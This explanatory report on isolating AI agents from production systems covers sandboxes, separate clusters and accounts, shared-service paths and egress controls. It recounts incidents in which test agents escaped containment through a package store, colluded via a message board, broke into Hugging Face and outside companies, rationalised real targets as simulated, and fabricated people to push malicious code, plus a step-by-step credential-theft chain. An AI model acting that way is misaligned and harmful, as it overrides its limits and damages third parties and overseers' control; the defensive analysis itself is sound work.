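
Agent Sandbox is a Kubernetes project that makes these runtimes easier to use for agents. *Open Collaboration for Secure AI Workloads* (Kaiser, 2025) reports that Google introduced it in November 2025. According to Kubernetes (2026), the project is needed because an agent requires a lasting identity and its own storage but is idle most of the time. The project adds an object type called Sandbox, which represents one pod that the company can pause and resume. It relies on gVisor or Kata Containers for isolation.

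The defaults and optional rules around the tool matter at least as much as the runtime. On Google's version, Google Cloud blocks network traffic by default, including traffic to the control plane. An optional admission policy in Kubernetes' *Secure Sandbox Admission Policy (VAP)* rejects any Sandbox that:

- does not use gVisor;
- carries a credential for the API server;
- uses the node's own network or mounts its files;
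- has no limits on processor time and memory.

Without a credential for the API server, the agent can't create pods, so it also can't exploit the containerd flaws directly. But the policy checks only Sandbox objects, so an agent that can create ordinary pods another way can bypass it.

Companies use Agent Sandbox to run too many agents to give each one its own cluster. *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026) reports that one cluster can provide 300 sandboxes per second, 90% of them within 200 milliseconds, by keeping a pool of pods ready. Creating a cluster is much slower. Lovable, an AI software-building service with more than 200,000 new projects a day, runs production workloads on Agent Sandbox, according to InfoQ (2026). At this scale, the sandboxes separate agents from one another, and the cluster boundary separates all of them from the company's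 other systems.

Agent Sandbox doesn't provide that second boundary. It installs its own custom resource definitions and a controller that serves the whole cluster, according to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*. Installing it in the production cluster would give the company another shared add-on to keep patched there.

### Virtual clusters

A virtual cluster gives the agent its own API server, controllers and etcd, which run inside a host cluster. The agent sends its commands to the virtual API server and normally has no access to the host cluster's API server. When the agent creates a pod in the virtual cluster, a synchronisation program creates a matching pod on the host cluster's nodes.

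The company can make the agent that tests Kubernetes software an administrator of the virtual cluster, where it can install and delete definitions without touching production's. The mistaken ClusterRoleBinding also becomes harmless to production, because it applies only to namespaces in the virtual cluster. The Kubernetes documentation recommends this arrangement for tenants that need full control of a cluster.

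However, the agent's pods still run on the host cluster's nodes, possibly beside production's. A virtual cluster doesn't protect against kernel flaws, so the company has to add dedicated nodes or small virtual machines. The synchronisation program is also a new shared component, with permission to create pods for the agent.

### A second cluster, and a second account

An agent with its own cluster shares no part of Kubernetes with production. Even if it is an administrator in its own cluster, escapes from its container and takes over every node, it gains no permissions in the production cluster. A flaw in an add-on in the agent's cluster exposes only that cluster's Secrets.

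The remaining risk depends on the network and the account. If both clusters are in one virtual network, the agent may still be able to reach production's add-ons. When disclosing the ingress-nginx flaw, the Kubernetes project warned that the pod network is often accessible to everything in the same virtual network, and sometimes to the whole corporate network. In that case, an agent in a second cluster could have used the flaw to take over the production cluster. A second virtual network with no route to production's pods would have prevented this.

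Two clusters in one account also share the account's permissions, so a carelessly written policy could let the agent delete the production cluster. Putting the agent's cluster in a second account guards against this.

Even then, both accounts rely on the provider's software. In September 2026, Google Cloud disclosed a missing permission check that could have let an attacker impersonate some programs' identities in another customer's project. The attacker would have needed the project's number and the names of certain identities. Google fixed the flaw on its own servers and found that nobody had exploited it. Such flaws appear to be much rarer than kernel flaws, but a company's only defense against them is to limit what each identity may do.

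### A separate cluster whose machines can administer production

Suppose the company's first cluster was for internal tools. A deployment program there used the cloud role attached to its machines to create the production cluster. The company later clears out the tools cluster and gives it to the coding agent. The two clusters are now in separate virtual networks with no route between them, and each has its own API server, etcd and nodes. According to the table above, this is a strong arrangement.

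But the machines still have their old role. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, EKS, whoever creates a cluster becomes its permanent administrator by default, according to AWS's *Identity and Access Management*. The role that created the production cluster can therefore still administer it, although nobody ever decided to give the agent that right. The agent could use the role as follows:

1. A program in the agent's pod asks the metadata service for the machine's cloud credentials.
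2. With these, it generates a login token for the production cluster. The token lasts 15 minutes, and the program can generate another at any time.
3. It sends a command to production's API server over the internet.
4. AWS confirms which role signed the token, and the production cluster finds that this role is an administrator. It carries out the command.

The first step often works because applications on any EKS node can obtain credentials for the role that the node uses to join the cluster and assign addresses to pods, according to AWS's *Restrict the use of host networking*. SUSE's *Kubernetes Security Best Practices* describes similar exposure on Azure, Google Cloud and DigitalOcean. The third step works because AWS makes a new cluster's API server accessible from the internet by default and relies on credentials to block unauthorized users.

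The agent can now read every Secret in production and delete the customer database, so the separate cluster has failed to isolate it. A carefully configured namespace in the production cluster would have been safer, because the agent would have had permissions over only that namespace. As at PocketOS, the agent can reach a credential that is valid in production, but here the cloud provider supplies it to the machine automatically, so searching the agent's files would not reveal the problem.

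A small virtual machine around the agent's code might not help either, because the request for credentials is an ordinary network request.

The company can break the chain at several points. EKS Auto Mode, in which AWS manages the nodes, breaks it at the first step. AWS's *EKS Auto Mode data plane* describes a limit on how many network hops the metadata service's token can travel. This stops pods from getting the token unless they use the node's own network, which the admission policy for Agent Sandbox forbids. The hop limit is a useful default, but the role remains on the machine, so an agent that escaped from its container could still collect the credentials.

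Making production's API server private blocks the third step because the agent has no route to production's network. If its cloud permissions allowed it, the role could still change the production cluster through AWS's management interface, and might be able to make the API server public again.

It is better to remove the role's administrator access. The company can delete the role's administrator entry on the production cluster and create future clusters with the automatic entry turned off. It should also reduce the role's cloud permissions, because an identity that can manage access entries can restore its own. Trend Micro's *EKS Cluster Node Group IAM Role Policies* recommends only two standard policies for a node's role, one for working as a node and one for downloading container images. An agent that stole such a role could learn some things about the account, but it could not administer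 the production cluster.

Moving the agent's cluster to a separate account would have prevented this accident. A role creates clusters in its own account, so a role in the agent's account would not have become production's administrator by default. But if the agent's machines are allowed to assume an administrator role in production, the four steps still work across accounts with one extra request.

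It is unclear how often companies have this problem. In 2024, Datadog found clusters on AWS, Azure and Google Cloud whose nodes had risky permissions, but it did not examine whether those permissions gave access to other clusters. A company can check for the problem by listing every identity with administrator rights on the production cluster and finding out which machines can use each one. The list should include any access tool that serves several clusters, since one such tool was the way into multiple clusters at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

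## Shared services that connect separate environments

The access tool at Hugging Face created an indirect path, which is a route from one environment to another through a third system that both can reach. A company can leave such a route open even when its agent and production systems are in different accounts, networks and clusters, because both usually need some of the same services.

### Design B as a graph

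Suppose the company fully builds design B, with no private connection to production and no production credential in the agent's files. The agent still shares three services with production: the package store, a login service that issues credentials to people and programs, and a build pipeline that tests code changes and installs the approved ones in production.

The company can draw this as a graph. An arrow from one system to another means the first can send something the second will act on, such as a request, a credential or a program to run.

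| From | To | Reason for the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| agent | package store | the agent requests packages and may be able to upload them |
| agent | login service | the agent's programs send it login requests |
| agent | build pipeline | the agent submits code, which the pipeline runs in tests |
| package store | internet | the store downloads packages it does not have yet |
| package store | production | production's machines install and run packages from the store |
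| login service | production | production accepts the credentials it issues |
| build pipeline | production | the pipeline installs new releases |

The graph leaves out whatever production itself can reach.

The arrows don't always point the same way as the network connections. When a production server installs a package, it opens the connection, so a firewall log shows traffic from production to the store. But the package comes back in the reply and runs in production, so anyone who controls the store can affect the server. A company that looks only for connections into production will miss this arrow.

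No arrow leads directly from the agent to production, but three two-step routes connect them. Software can count these routes with a matrix *M*, in which *M*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if an arrow leads from system *i* to system *j* and 0 otherwise. The number of two-step routes is the sum, over every system *k*, of *M*(agent, *k*) × *M*(*k*, production). The store, the login service and the pipeline each contribute 1 × 1, and every other system contributes 0, so the total is 3.

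If the company had removed a direct link to production, the agent would still have had three of its four routes there. Removing the link would make harm less likely, because the agent would then need a flaw, an excessive permission or a careless approval in one of the three services. How much less likely depends on the services. Suppose, with invented figures, that each service independently had a 2% chance per year of letting an agent through. The chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. Making one of the three perfectly secure would lower it only to about 4.0%.

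A company can find indirect paths to production by listing every system the agent can affect, then every system those can affect, and repeating until the list stops growing. It has to count credentials as well as connections. For example, a monitoring tool with an administrator login for both environments belongs on the list even if the agent can only send it log messages.

### Removing the two-step routes

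The simplest remedy for the package store is for the company to run one store for agents and another for production, with different credentials, and never let production install anything from the agents' store. An agent that took full control of its own store would then gain nothing in production, though it would still gain a route to the internet if that store downloads packages by itself.

A one-way copy removes the internet route as well. An import program outside the agent's environment downloads approved packages and writes them to the agents' store, which has no outbound access:

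```
internet -> import program -> agents' package store -> agent
```

Here the arrows show which way the packages travel, and nothing travels back. A small risk remains if the import program connects to the store directly, because a compromised store could attack the program through its replies. The program can avoid this by writing to a storage bucket that the store reads, and it should hold no production credentials in any case. The main drawback is that an agent's job fails or waits if it needs a package that nobody has imported.

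The agent's environment can also have its own login service, or at least its own directory of users, so that no credential issued there works in production. On Azure, this is the second tenant described earlier.

The build pipeline is harder to separate because the agent's job is to deliver code. A second pipeline in the agent's account can run the tests, which keeps unreviewed code away from the credentials that install releases. The production pipeline then accepts only changes that a person has approved. The agent's code can still reach production this way, and the reviewer may approve it too readily, as Claude Code users did with permission requests.

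| Arrangement | Routes to production | Routes to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Direct link and three shared services | 4 | 1 |
| No direct link | 3 | 1 |
| Second package store that downloads its own packages | 2 | 1 |
| Second package store filled by one-way copy | 2 | 0 |
| Separate login service as well | 1 | 0 |
| Separate pipeline for tests as well | 1, through a reviewer | 0 |

A company with design A could also take all of these steps. Design B has one advantage here, because a cloud role on the machines that run the agents' store would normally have permissions only in the agents' account.

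### The package store at OpenAI

The most thoroughly documented failure of this kind happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and then broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use security flaws in software. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous security work.

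OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a research environment that gave each run its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python. Network rules outside the container controlled what it could connect to. The ExploitGym containers had no direct internet access. They installed software from an Artifactory package store that OpenAI hosted itself. Many other research workloads used the same store with the same credential. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the store had internet access so that it could download packages.

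The store therefore connected each container indirectly to the internet and to every other container that used the store.

The agents used the second path first. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not find a file it needed, so it left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. The shared credential allowed all of this, so the agents did not need to exploit a flaw. A high score for segmentedness therefore means little if the machines share a store that users can write to as well as read.

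Late in May, agents also began to reach the internet through flaws in the store. They posted their findings to the message board, so a discovery in one container became available in the others.

### A repair that left the routes in place

OpenAI had a chance to close these routes before the break-in. On 26 June, agents obtained administrator rights over the store, and on 4 July their heavy use made it unavailable. Staff investigating the outage found the intrusion and took the store offline. OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the requests the agents had misused, and brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July. Security evaluations resumed the next day.

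Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents used a different, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through the store again. Later that day they rebuilt the message board, although they no longer had the shared credential. The repair had fixed the known weaknesses, but the containers could still reach the store and the store could still reach the internet, so agents capable of finding new flaws soon reopened the routes.

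One team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of either. They were repairing a damaged service, and the outage would have given them no reason to ask whether the containers should share it.

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet from there. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through the package store. The rule against direct access worked even after the sandbox had failed, but it did not keep the agent off the internet, because the company had to let the agent reach the store and the store reach the internet.

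In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents escaped by moving through the research environment until they found a machine with internet access. But the technical report, published five weeks later after a longer investigation, describes the package store as their main way out.

### How far the agents got at Hugging Face

The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their test. They used an application run by a customer of Modal, another cloud host, as an outside base. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction at length, reports that this base had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster.

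Hugging Face processes datasets that users upload to its public site on production machines, so uploaded files travel from the internet into production by design. Anyone with an account could therefore send data that a production machine would act on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) identifies this processing as the point of entry in the incident.

The agents then moved further through other shared systems. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and took full control of at least one of the machines those workers ran on. An agent used a compromised worker's credential to read a secret belonging to the tool Hugging Face used to manage access to its Kubernetes clusters. With that secret, the agent listed about 54 destinations.

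OpenAI reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to one connected cluster and, in another, created a pod with extensive rights over its host machine. Hugging Face's disclosure refers to "several internal clusters". This confirmed access is narrower than the list of 54 destinations, but the list shows what the tool connected, and a tool with access to every cluster removes part of the benefit of separating them. The agents went from running commands in one pod to having administrative access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

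The agents also found a credential for Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff join the company's internal network over the internet. They used it to add their outside base to that network. This got them past the network restrictions around Hugging Face's code, and they downloaded four private code repositories. The VPN was another indirect path because it admitted anyone with the right credential, so the network boundary depended on how well that credential was protected.

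Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and its software packages were clean. According to *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets and some records of search queries. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which achieved nothing. Hugging Face considers the weaknesses familiar, including overly broad access, long-lived credentials and an exposed metadata service, but the number of routes the agents could try was unusual.

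### How far the agents got at OpenAI

The package store was also a route deeper into OpenAI's research infrastructure because it supplied container images, the files from which containers start, to other research workloads. Beginning on 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted image in the store with one of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran the replacement. If one had, the agent's program would have entered another environment without opening a connection to it, just as a package travels from the store to production in the graph of design B.

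On 19 July, agents escaped from one of the store's containers, took control of the machine it ran on, and then gained administrator rights over a research cluster. In another run the same day, agents from a different model used material that earlier agents had left in the store to regain administrator rights over it. Access gained in one test had in effect carried over through the store to another test six days later, and deleting the earlier agents' containers could not have prevented this.

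The agents got credentials for OpenAI's cloud services from the cluster. These services included the one that stores OpenAI's secrets, where the agents read 956 entries. They also used their new cloud permissions to create public load balancers, which accept internet traffic and pass it to internal machines. This may have exposed a limited part of the research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI treats these events as separate from those that led to Hugging Face.

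The load balancers show that a map of indirect paths can become outdated, because a program with permission to change the network can add new paths. At the start of July, the agents were looking for a way out through connections that OpenAI had built, but by 19 July they could build their own. A company with an accurate map would still have to find out which systems on it hold a credential that can change the network.

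OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect its customer data or the function and availability of its products. This is weak evidence for any particular kind of separation, because OpenAI refers to a research environment without stating whether research and products were in different accounts, virtual networks or clusters. The agents were also looking for answers to a test and had little reason to search customer data for them.

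Outsiders have checked part of the account. OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examines what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, a period that ends before the takeover of the research cluster on 19 July.

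### Bad design or a new kind of attacker

Security specialists drew different lessons from the incident. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026) argues that it was an ordinary isolation failure, because OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another but let all of them reach one component with network access. It adds that engineers have long designed sandboxes assuming that something will eventually escape. The experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) were more concerned with the models' abilities. They thought that standard network restrictions might no longer be enough for the models best at hacking, and that tests of their hacking abilities may have to take place in a completely closed environment.

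Horatau is right about the architecture. A graph of the connections would have shown a route from the containers through the package store to the internet, whichever model was running. But the route caused little trouble until agents could find unknown flaws in a commercial product and share them with one another. Many companies run a package store with the same connections and have reasonably relied on it being hard to break into. The design is still at fault, but the models' ability changes how much a company should spend to avoid it.

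An ordinary coding agent may also be less dangerous than the agents in this case. These agents had instructions to break software, far more computing time than a customer would normally buy, and some tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the surrounding infrastructure during the test and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses.

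A hundredfold reduction is substantial, but a company that runs agents on hundreds of thousands of jobs can't treat the remaining risk as zero. Blocked tasks are also common outside tests. The PocketOS agent searched for a credential after a much smaller obstacle, and an agent that can't install a package has an obvious reason to examine the package store.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began with emergency measures on 20 July, blocking all outbound network access from its research containers and cutting them off from the package store, which it later removed from that environment. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company shut down the container service that day and that some training of its latest models stayed paused for two weeks.

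The lasting changes fall into four groups:

- High-risk or untrusted code from a model must run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine.
- Two separate layers of network control apply to that code, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster's infrastructure.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these sandboxes can still reach.
- Technical controls are meant to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries or opening new ways out.

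The first two would probably not have stopped the July escape on their own. The test already ran inside a virtual machine, which an agent took over, and the outbound rule had already refused a direct connection. A second layer protects against a mistake in the first or an agent that gains control of the machine enforcing it. However, both layers have to let through any traffic the agent legitimately needs, so neither blocks a route through an approved service.

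OpenAI's third change addresses that route by forbidding high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. It makes an exception for a service that supplies stored copies of internet content to specific workflows. If the service supplies only stored copies, it is much closer to a one-way copy than the old package store was. However, OpenAI lets some other research workloads fetch live pages through it, case by case.

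Before the July break-in, some research workloads had used an earlier service for controlled web access. In May, agents used that service to create repositories on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI has no evidence linking these events to the break-in, but they show that agents can also send messages out through a service built to control web access.

The fourth change, which deals with the load balancers, works only if permission to change the boundary is held outside the environment it surrounds, as with the service control policies described earlier. If one stolen cloud credential can alter the sandbox's network rules, the cluster's rules and the list of public load balancers, the two layers of network control are not independent in practice.

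OpenAI had not finished this work when it published its account on 26 August. Some research had slowly resumed under the new controls, but other workloads still needed upgrades. The company is also using its own models to attack its boundaries continually. This should help it find flaws that may remain in a service after one is fixed, a problem that the July repair exposed.

### The test tenant at Microsoft

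Separate environments failed in a similar way before AI agents were involved. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a hacking group linked to the Russian state had been reading the email of some Microsoft employees. The group had entered the previous November by guessing the password of an account in an old, non-production test tenant. The account did not require a second login step.

The test tenant that the group broke into contained an old application that also had high-level permissions in Microsoft's corporate environment. The group took over the application and used those permissions to open corporate mailboxes, including some belonging to senior leaders and to security and legal staff. A second tenant is the strongest separation that Azure offers for identities, and without those permissions it should have limited the group to test data.

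```
test account -> test application -> corporate email
```

This indirect path consisted entirely of permissions. No one needed to connect the two environments' networks, so a review of firewall rules and peering links would not have found it. It resembles the roles that trust another account, but was harder to recognize because the application looked like a harmless leftover from testing.

After the first break-in, Microsoft initially found no evidence that the group had reached source code or production systems. In March 2024, it reported that the group had used information from the stolen emails to get into some source code repositories and internal systems. Email was thus another connecting service, because staff had sent one another information that helped the group gain access elsewhere. Microsoft still had no evidence that the group had compromised the systems it hosts for customers.

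An agent environment could easily end up like that test tenant. People regard it as unimportant because it contains no customer data, so they tolerate weaker logins and forget old grants. The best place to look for these grants is the production side, where a company can list every outside identity or application with permissions and remove any that nobody can explain.

### When the provider's own isolation fails

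One shared service remains in every version of design B, namely the cloud provider, whose software has to keep all of its customers apart.

In August 2021, researchers at Wiz disclosed a flaw in Cosmos DB, a database service on Microsoft Azure. A series of weaknesses in the service's notebook feature, which let customers explore their data in a web page, allowed a customer to obtain the keys to other customers' databases. Those customers were often unrelated companies with separate subscriptions, and the flaw could expose their data even if they had made no mistake.

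Microsoft turned the feature off within two days of Wiz's report and advised affected customers to replace their keys. It found no sign that anyone except the researchers had used the flaw. It also said that databases restricted to chosen networks had extra protection, because a stolen key alone did not get a caller past the network rule. The separation between accounts failed here, but an ordinary network restriction could still have protected the data.

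This is a good reason to keep strict network rules around production even after the agents move to another account. It isn't a strong argument against separate accounts, because a shared account would have relied on the same software.

A company can remove the provider from the graph only by running its agents with a different provider or on its own machines. Few companies would do that for this reason alone, and they would still have to deliver the agents' code to production. A cheaper protection is to keep a backup of the customer database with a second provider, where no credential used at the first can delete it. The agent at PocketOS likewise could not reach the backup that saved the company's data.

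## Outbound access from a separate environment

A company may isolate an agent to protect its own production systems, or to keep the agent from harming anyone. Design B does much to protect production, but on its own it does nothing to protect outsiders, because an agent in a separate account can attack a stranger's database as easily as an agent in the production account can.

A new AWS account has no permissions over production, but it comes with a default virtual network that has a route to the internet and doesn't restrict outbound traffic. If a company runs its coding agent there without changing these defaults, its customer database is fairly safe from the agent, but these defaults don't protect other companies' databases.

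### A connection nobody knew was open

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began searching its own security tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, Claude reached the internet and broke into an outside organisation's production systems.

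The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve hidden data. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments. Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were actually connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew about the connection until the review.

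In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, far beyond its security tests, and found no other case as serious as these four:

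| Model | Runs | Consequences outside the test |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | took credentials and user data from a real company and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then got into a security company's database |
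| Internal research model | 1 | broke into one company's application, then stopped |

The isolation protected Anthropic. According to the July report, the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure that had no access to the company's sensitive internal systems or customer data. All the known damage was to organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. As in OpenAI's case, this is only weak evidence that the separation works, because Claude had little reason to attack it.

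Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude didn't have to bypass any barrier to get out, because the connection was already open. It then broke into outside systems with basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. By the time of its July report, Anthropic had made contact with two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Even a company that confines its own agents perfectly has to defend its production systems against agents run by others.

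### Why the prompt was not a boundary

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Claude's written reasoning kept describing the internet as part of the simulation, and Anthropic took this at face value. By September it had changed its mind, and it now thinks the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were reckless in pursuing the task.

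The evidence comes from restarting the models at chosen points in the original runs with altered information. When the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous. The internal research model had stopped by itself in the original run, which looked encouraging in July, but it continued in most of the reruns.

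Opus 4.7 behaved differently. It recognised that its target was a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, but because the connection was open, it assumed that the company was part of the exercise and that the attack was permitted. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed, so better instructions would have helped, though they might not have been enough for Mythos 5.

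Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. That seems right, since each depended on an outside connection.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. According to the company's statement in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), its model exploited a vulnerability in another company's service. Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the internet access to a mistake by its evaluation partner. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted this as the third such disclosure in a few weeks. At both Anthropic and Meta, the mistake involved an environment that the developer did not run alone, so the developer could not tell whether it had internet access by checking its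 own settings.

### Deliberate internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access. The agents needed to download tools, and AISI wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* covers one security challenge, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet.

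Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The five other models took none in a combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to strangers. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that some of the actions had limited effects and that in several cases only an alert person prevented a worse outcome.

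As at Anthropic, the boundary around the institute's own systems held. The agents ran in virtual machines separated from the rest of AISI's infrastructure, and none of them tried to break out or attack it. But the internet connection weakened the separation between agents. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. GitHub played the same role for these agents as the package store had for OpenAI's, and AISI could not have prevented this by separating the virtual machines more strictly.

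Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, while six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. These rates are weak evidence of which organisation's agents were more dangerous. Every AISI agent had internet access, but Anthropic does not state how many of its runs had an open connection. AISI's count includes failed attempts, whereas Anthropic counted break-ins. Some of AISI's prompts also contained a mistake that led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge by legitimate means. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same.

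In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker interviews two researchers who drew different conclusions from the AISI case. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions involved, since people asked the systems to hack and put them in permissive environments. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety lab Apollo Research, is more worried because models from several developers choose unauthorised routes even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Both views give a reason to restrict outbound access, since Mitchell's implies that granting it was a bad decision people can reverse, and Hobbhahn's implies that they should expect the next model to misuse it too.

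### Blocking outbound traffic by default

The most direct remedy is to deny outbound traffic by default. In design B, the company would remove the agent network's internet gateway, restrict the agent's security group as in design A, and filter DNS separately.

An agent that administers its own account could undo all of this by creating a new gateway. The company therefore has to hold the restriction outside the account, for example with this service control policy:

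```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": [
      "ec2:CreateInternetGateway",
      "ec2:AttachInternetGateway",
      "ec2:CreateEgressOnlyInternetGateway",
      "ec2:CreateDefaultVpc",
      "ec2:CreateVpcPeeringConnection",
      "ec2:AcceptVpcPeeringConnection"
    ],
    "Resource": "*"
  }]
}
```

The policy blocks new routes out of the network but leaves existing ones open, so the company must first delete the account's default network. The policy should also block VPNs and transit hubs. It doesn't cover AWS services that run a customer's code outside the customer's network. A Lambda function, for example, has internet access unless someone attaches it to a virtual network. The company would therefore also have to limit which services the account can use, which removes some of the freedom that made a separate account attractive for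 the agent.

Anthropic now denies outbound connections by default on its own computing clusters, as part of a security effort that began in April 2026. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that this effort missed evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. The open connection at Irregular was in one of these environments.

### Allowlists and filtering proxies

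Few agents can work without an outside connection. An allowlist names the sites an agent may contact. All of the agent's web traffic must pass through a proxy, a program outside the environment that enforces the list. The simplest proxies read only the site's name, because the rest of the traffic is encrypted.

Filtering by site name is coarse because it doesn't distinguish between different actions on the same site. If the coding agent needs to download public code from GitHub, a list that allows GitHub also allows the agent to post messages there and propose changes to strangers' projects, as the agent in AISI's test did. The list would have stopped some of that agent's other actions, such as sending files through a file-transfer service, but not the most serious one.

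A stricter proxy decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again before sending it on, so it can allow some uses of a site and refuse others. For example, it can allow code downloads and block uploads by checking the address that the version-control program Git requests over the web. The address contains "git-upload-pack" for a download and "git-receive-pack" for an upload, because Git names the transfer from the server's side. The proxy would need further rules for GitHub's web pages and programming interface, and someone would have to revise these whenever the site changes.

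Decryption also has drawbacks. Every program in the agent's environment must accept the proxy's certificate as genuine, and some reject it. The proxy can't make reading completely harmless, because even a request to read a page sends out an address chosen by the agent, which can contain information. The proxy is also a shared service with internet access, so a flaw in it would give a capable agent the same opportunity that OpenAI's package store did.

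### Stored copies of web pages

A company can save web pages in advance and let the agent read the copies, instead of filtering live traffic. For a coding agent, the pages might be the manuals for the libraries it uses. The agent's requests go only to the store of saved pages, so it can't change anything on the original site or send the site's owner a message. As with the one-way copy for packages, the store must not fetch missing pages on demand.

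Stored pages go out of date, and many useful pages can't be stored because a site generates them in response to a query or shows them only after a login. Copying a page also doesn't remove any malicious instructions planted in it. But the company can scan the copies before any agent reads them, and an agent that follows a planted instruction can't send data to anyone outside.

### Keys that stay outside

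An agent whose model runs elsewhere needs at least one outside connection, to the model's API. Under the practices Anthropic published on 31 August, a security test should have only this outside connection by default, and the API keys must stay outside the environment.

A relay can let an agent use a model without giving it the key. The agent's program sends its request to the relay without a key, and the relay adds the key and forwards the request. An agent that searched every file and process in its environment would find no key to copy, so it could not use the model from another machine where nobody was monitoring it. PocketOS would have been safer if such a relay had held its domain token and forwarded only requests about domains.

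A relay that forwards everything protects the key from theft but not from misuse, since the agent can still do whatever the key allows through the relay. Some model providers also offer web search or code execution through the same API as the model. These tools run on the provider's machines, where the company's firewall can't control them. To keep the environment sealed, the relay has to refuse requests that turn them on.

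### Checking the connection before each run

None of these controls helps if someone believes a connection is closed when it is open. Anthropic now expects its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. For the coding agent in design B, a check could consist of a few attempts made from the agent's own container, with the settings the agent will have:

| Attempt | Expected result |
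|---|---|
| connect to a public internet address by number | fails |
| look up the name of an outside site | fails |
| repeat both over IPv6 | fails |
| ask the package store for a public package that nobody has imported | store refuses |
| ask the metadata service for a cloud credential | no credential |
| send a short request to the model | succeeds |

If any result differs, the run should not start. The first attempt takes seconds and would probably have revealed the open connections in Irregular's environments. The fourth tests for an indirect path. If the package arrives, the store must have fetched it from the internet, and the agent has a possible way out. The last attempt is needed because a container with a broken network would otherwise pass every test.

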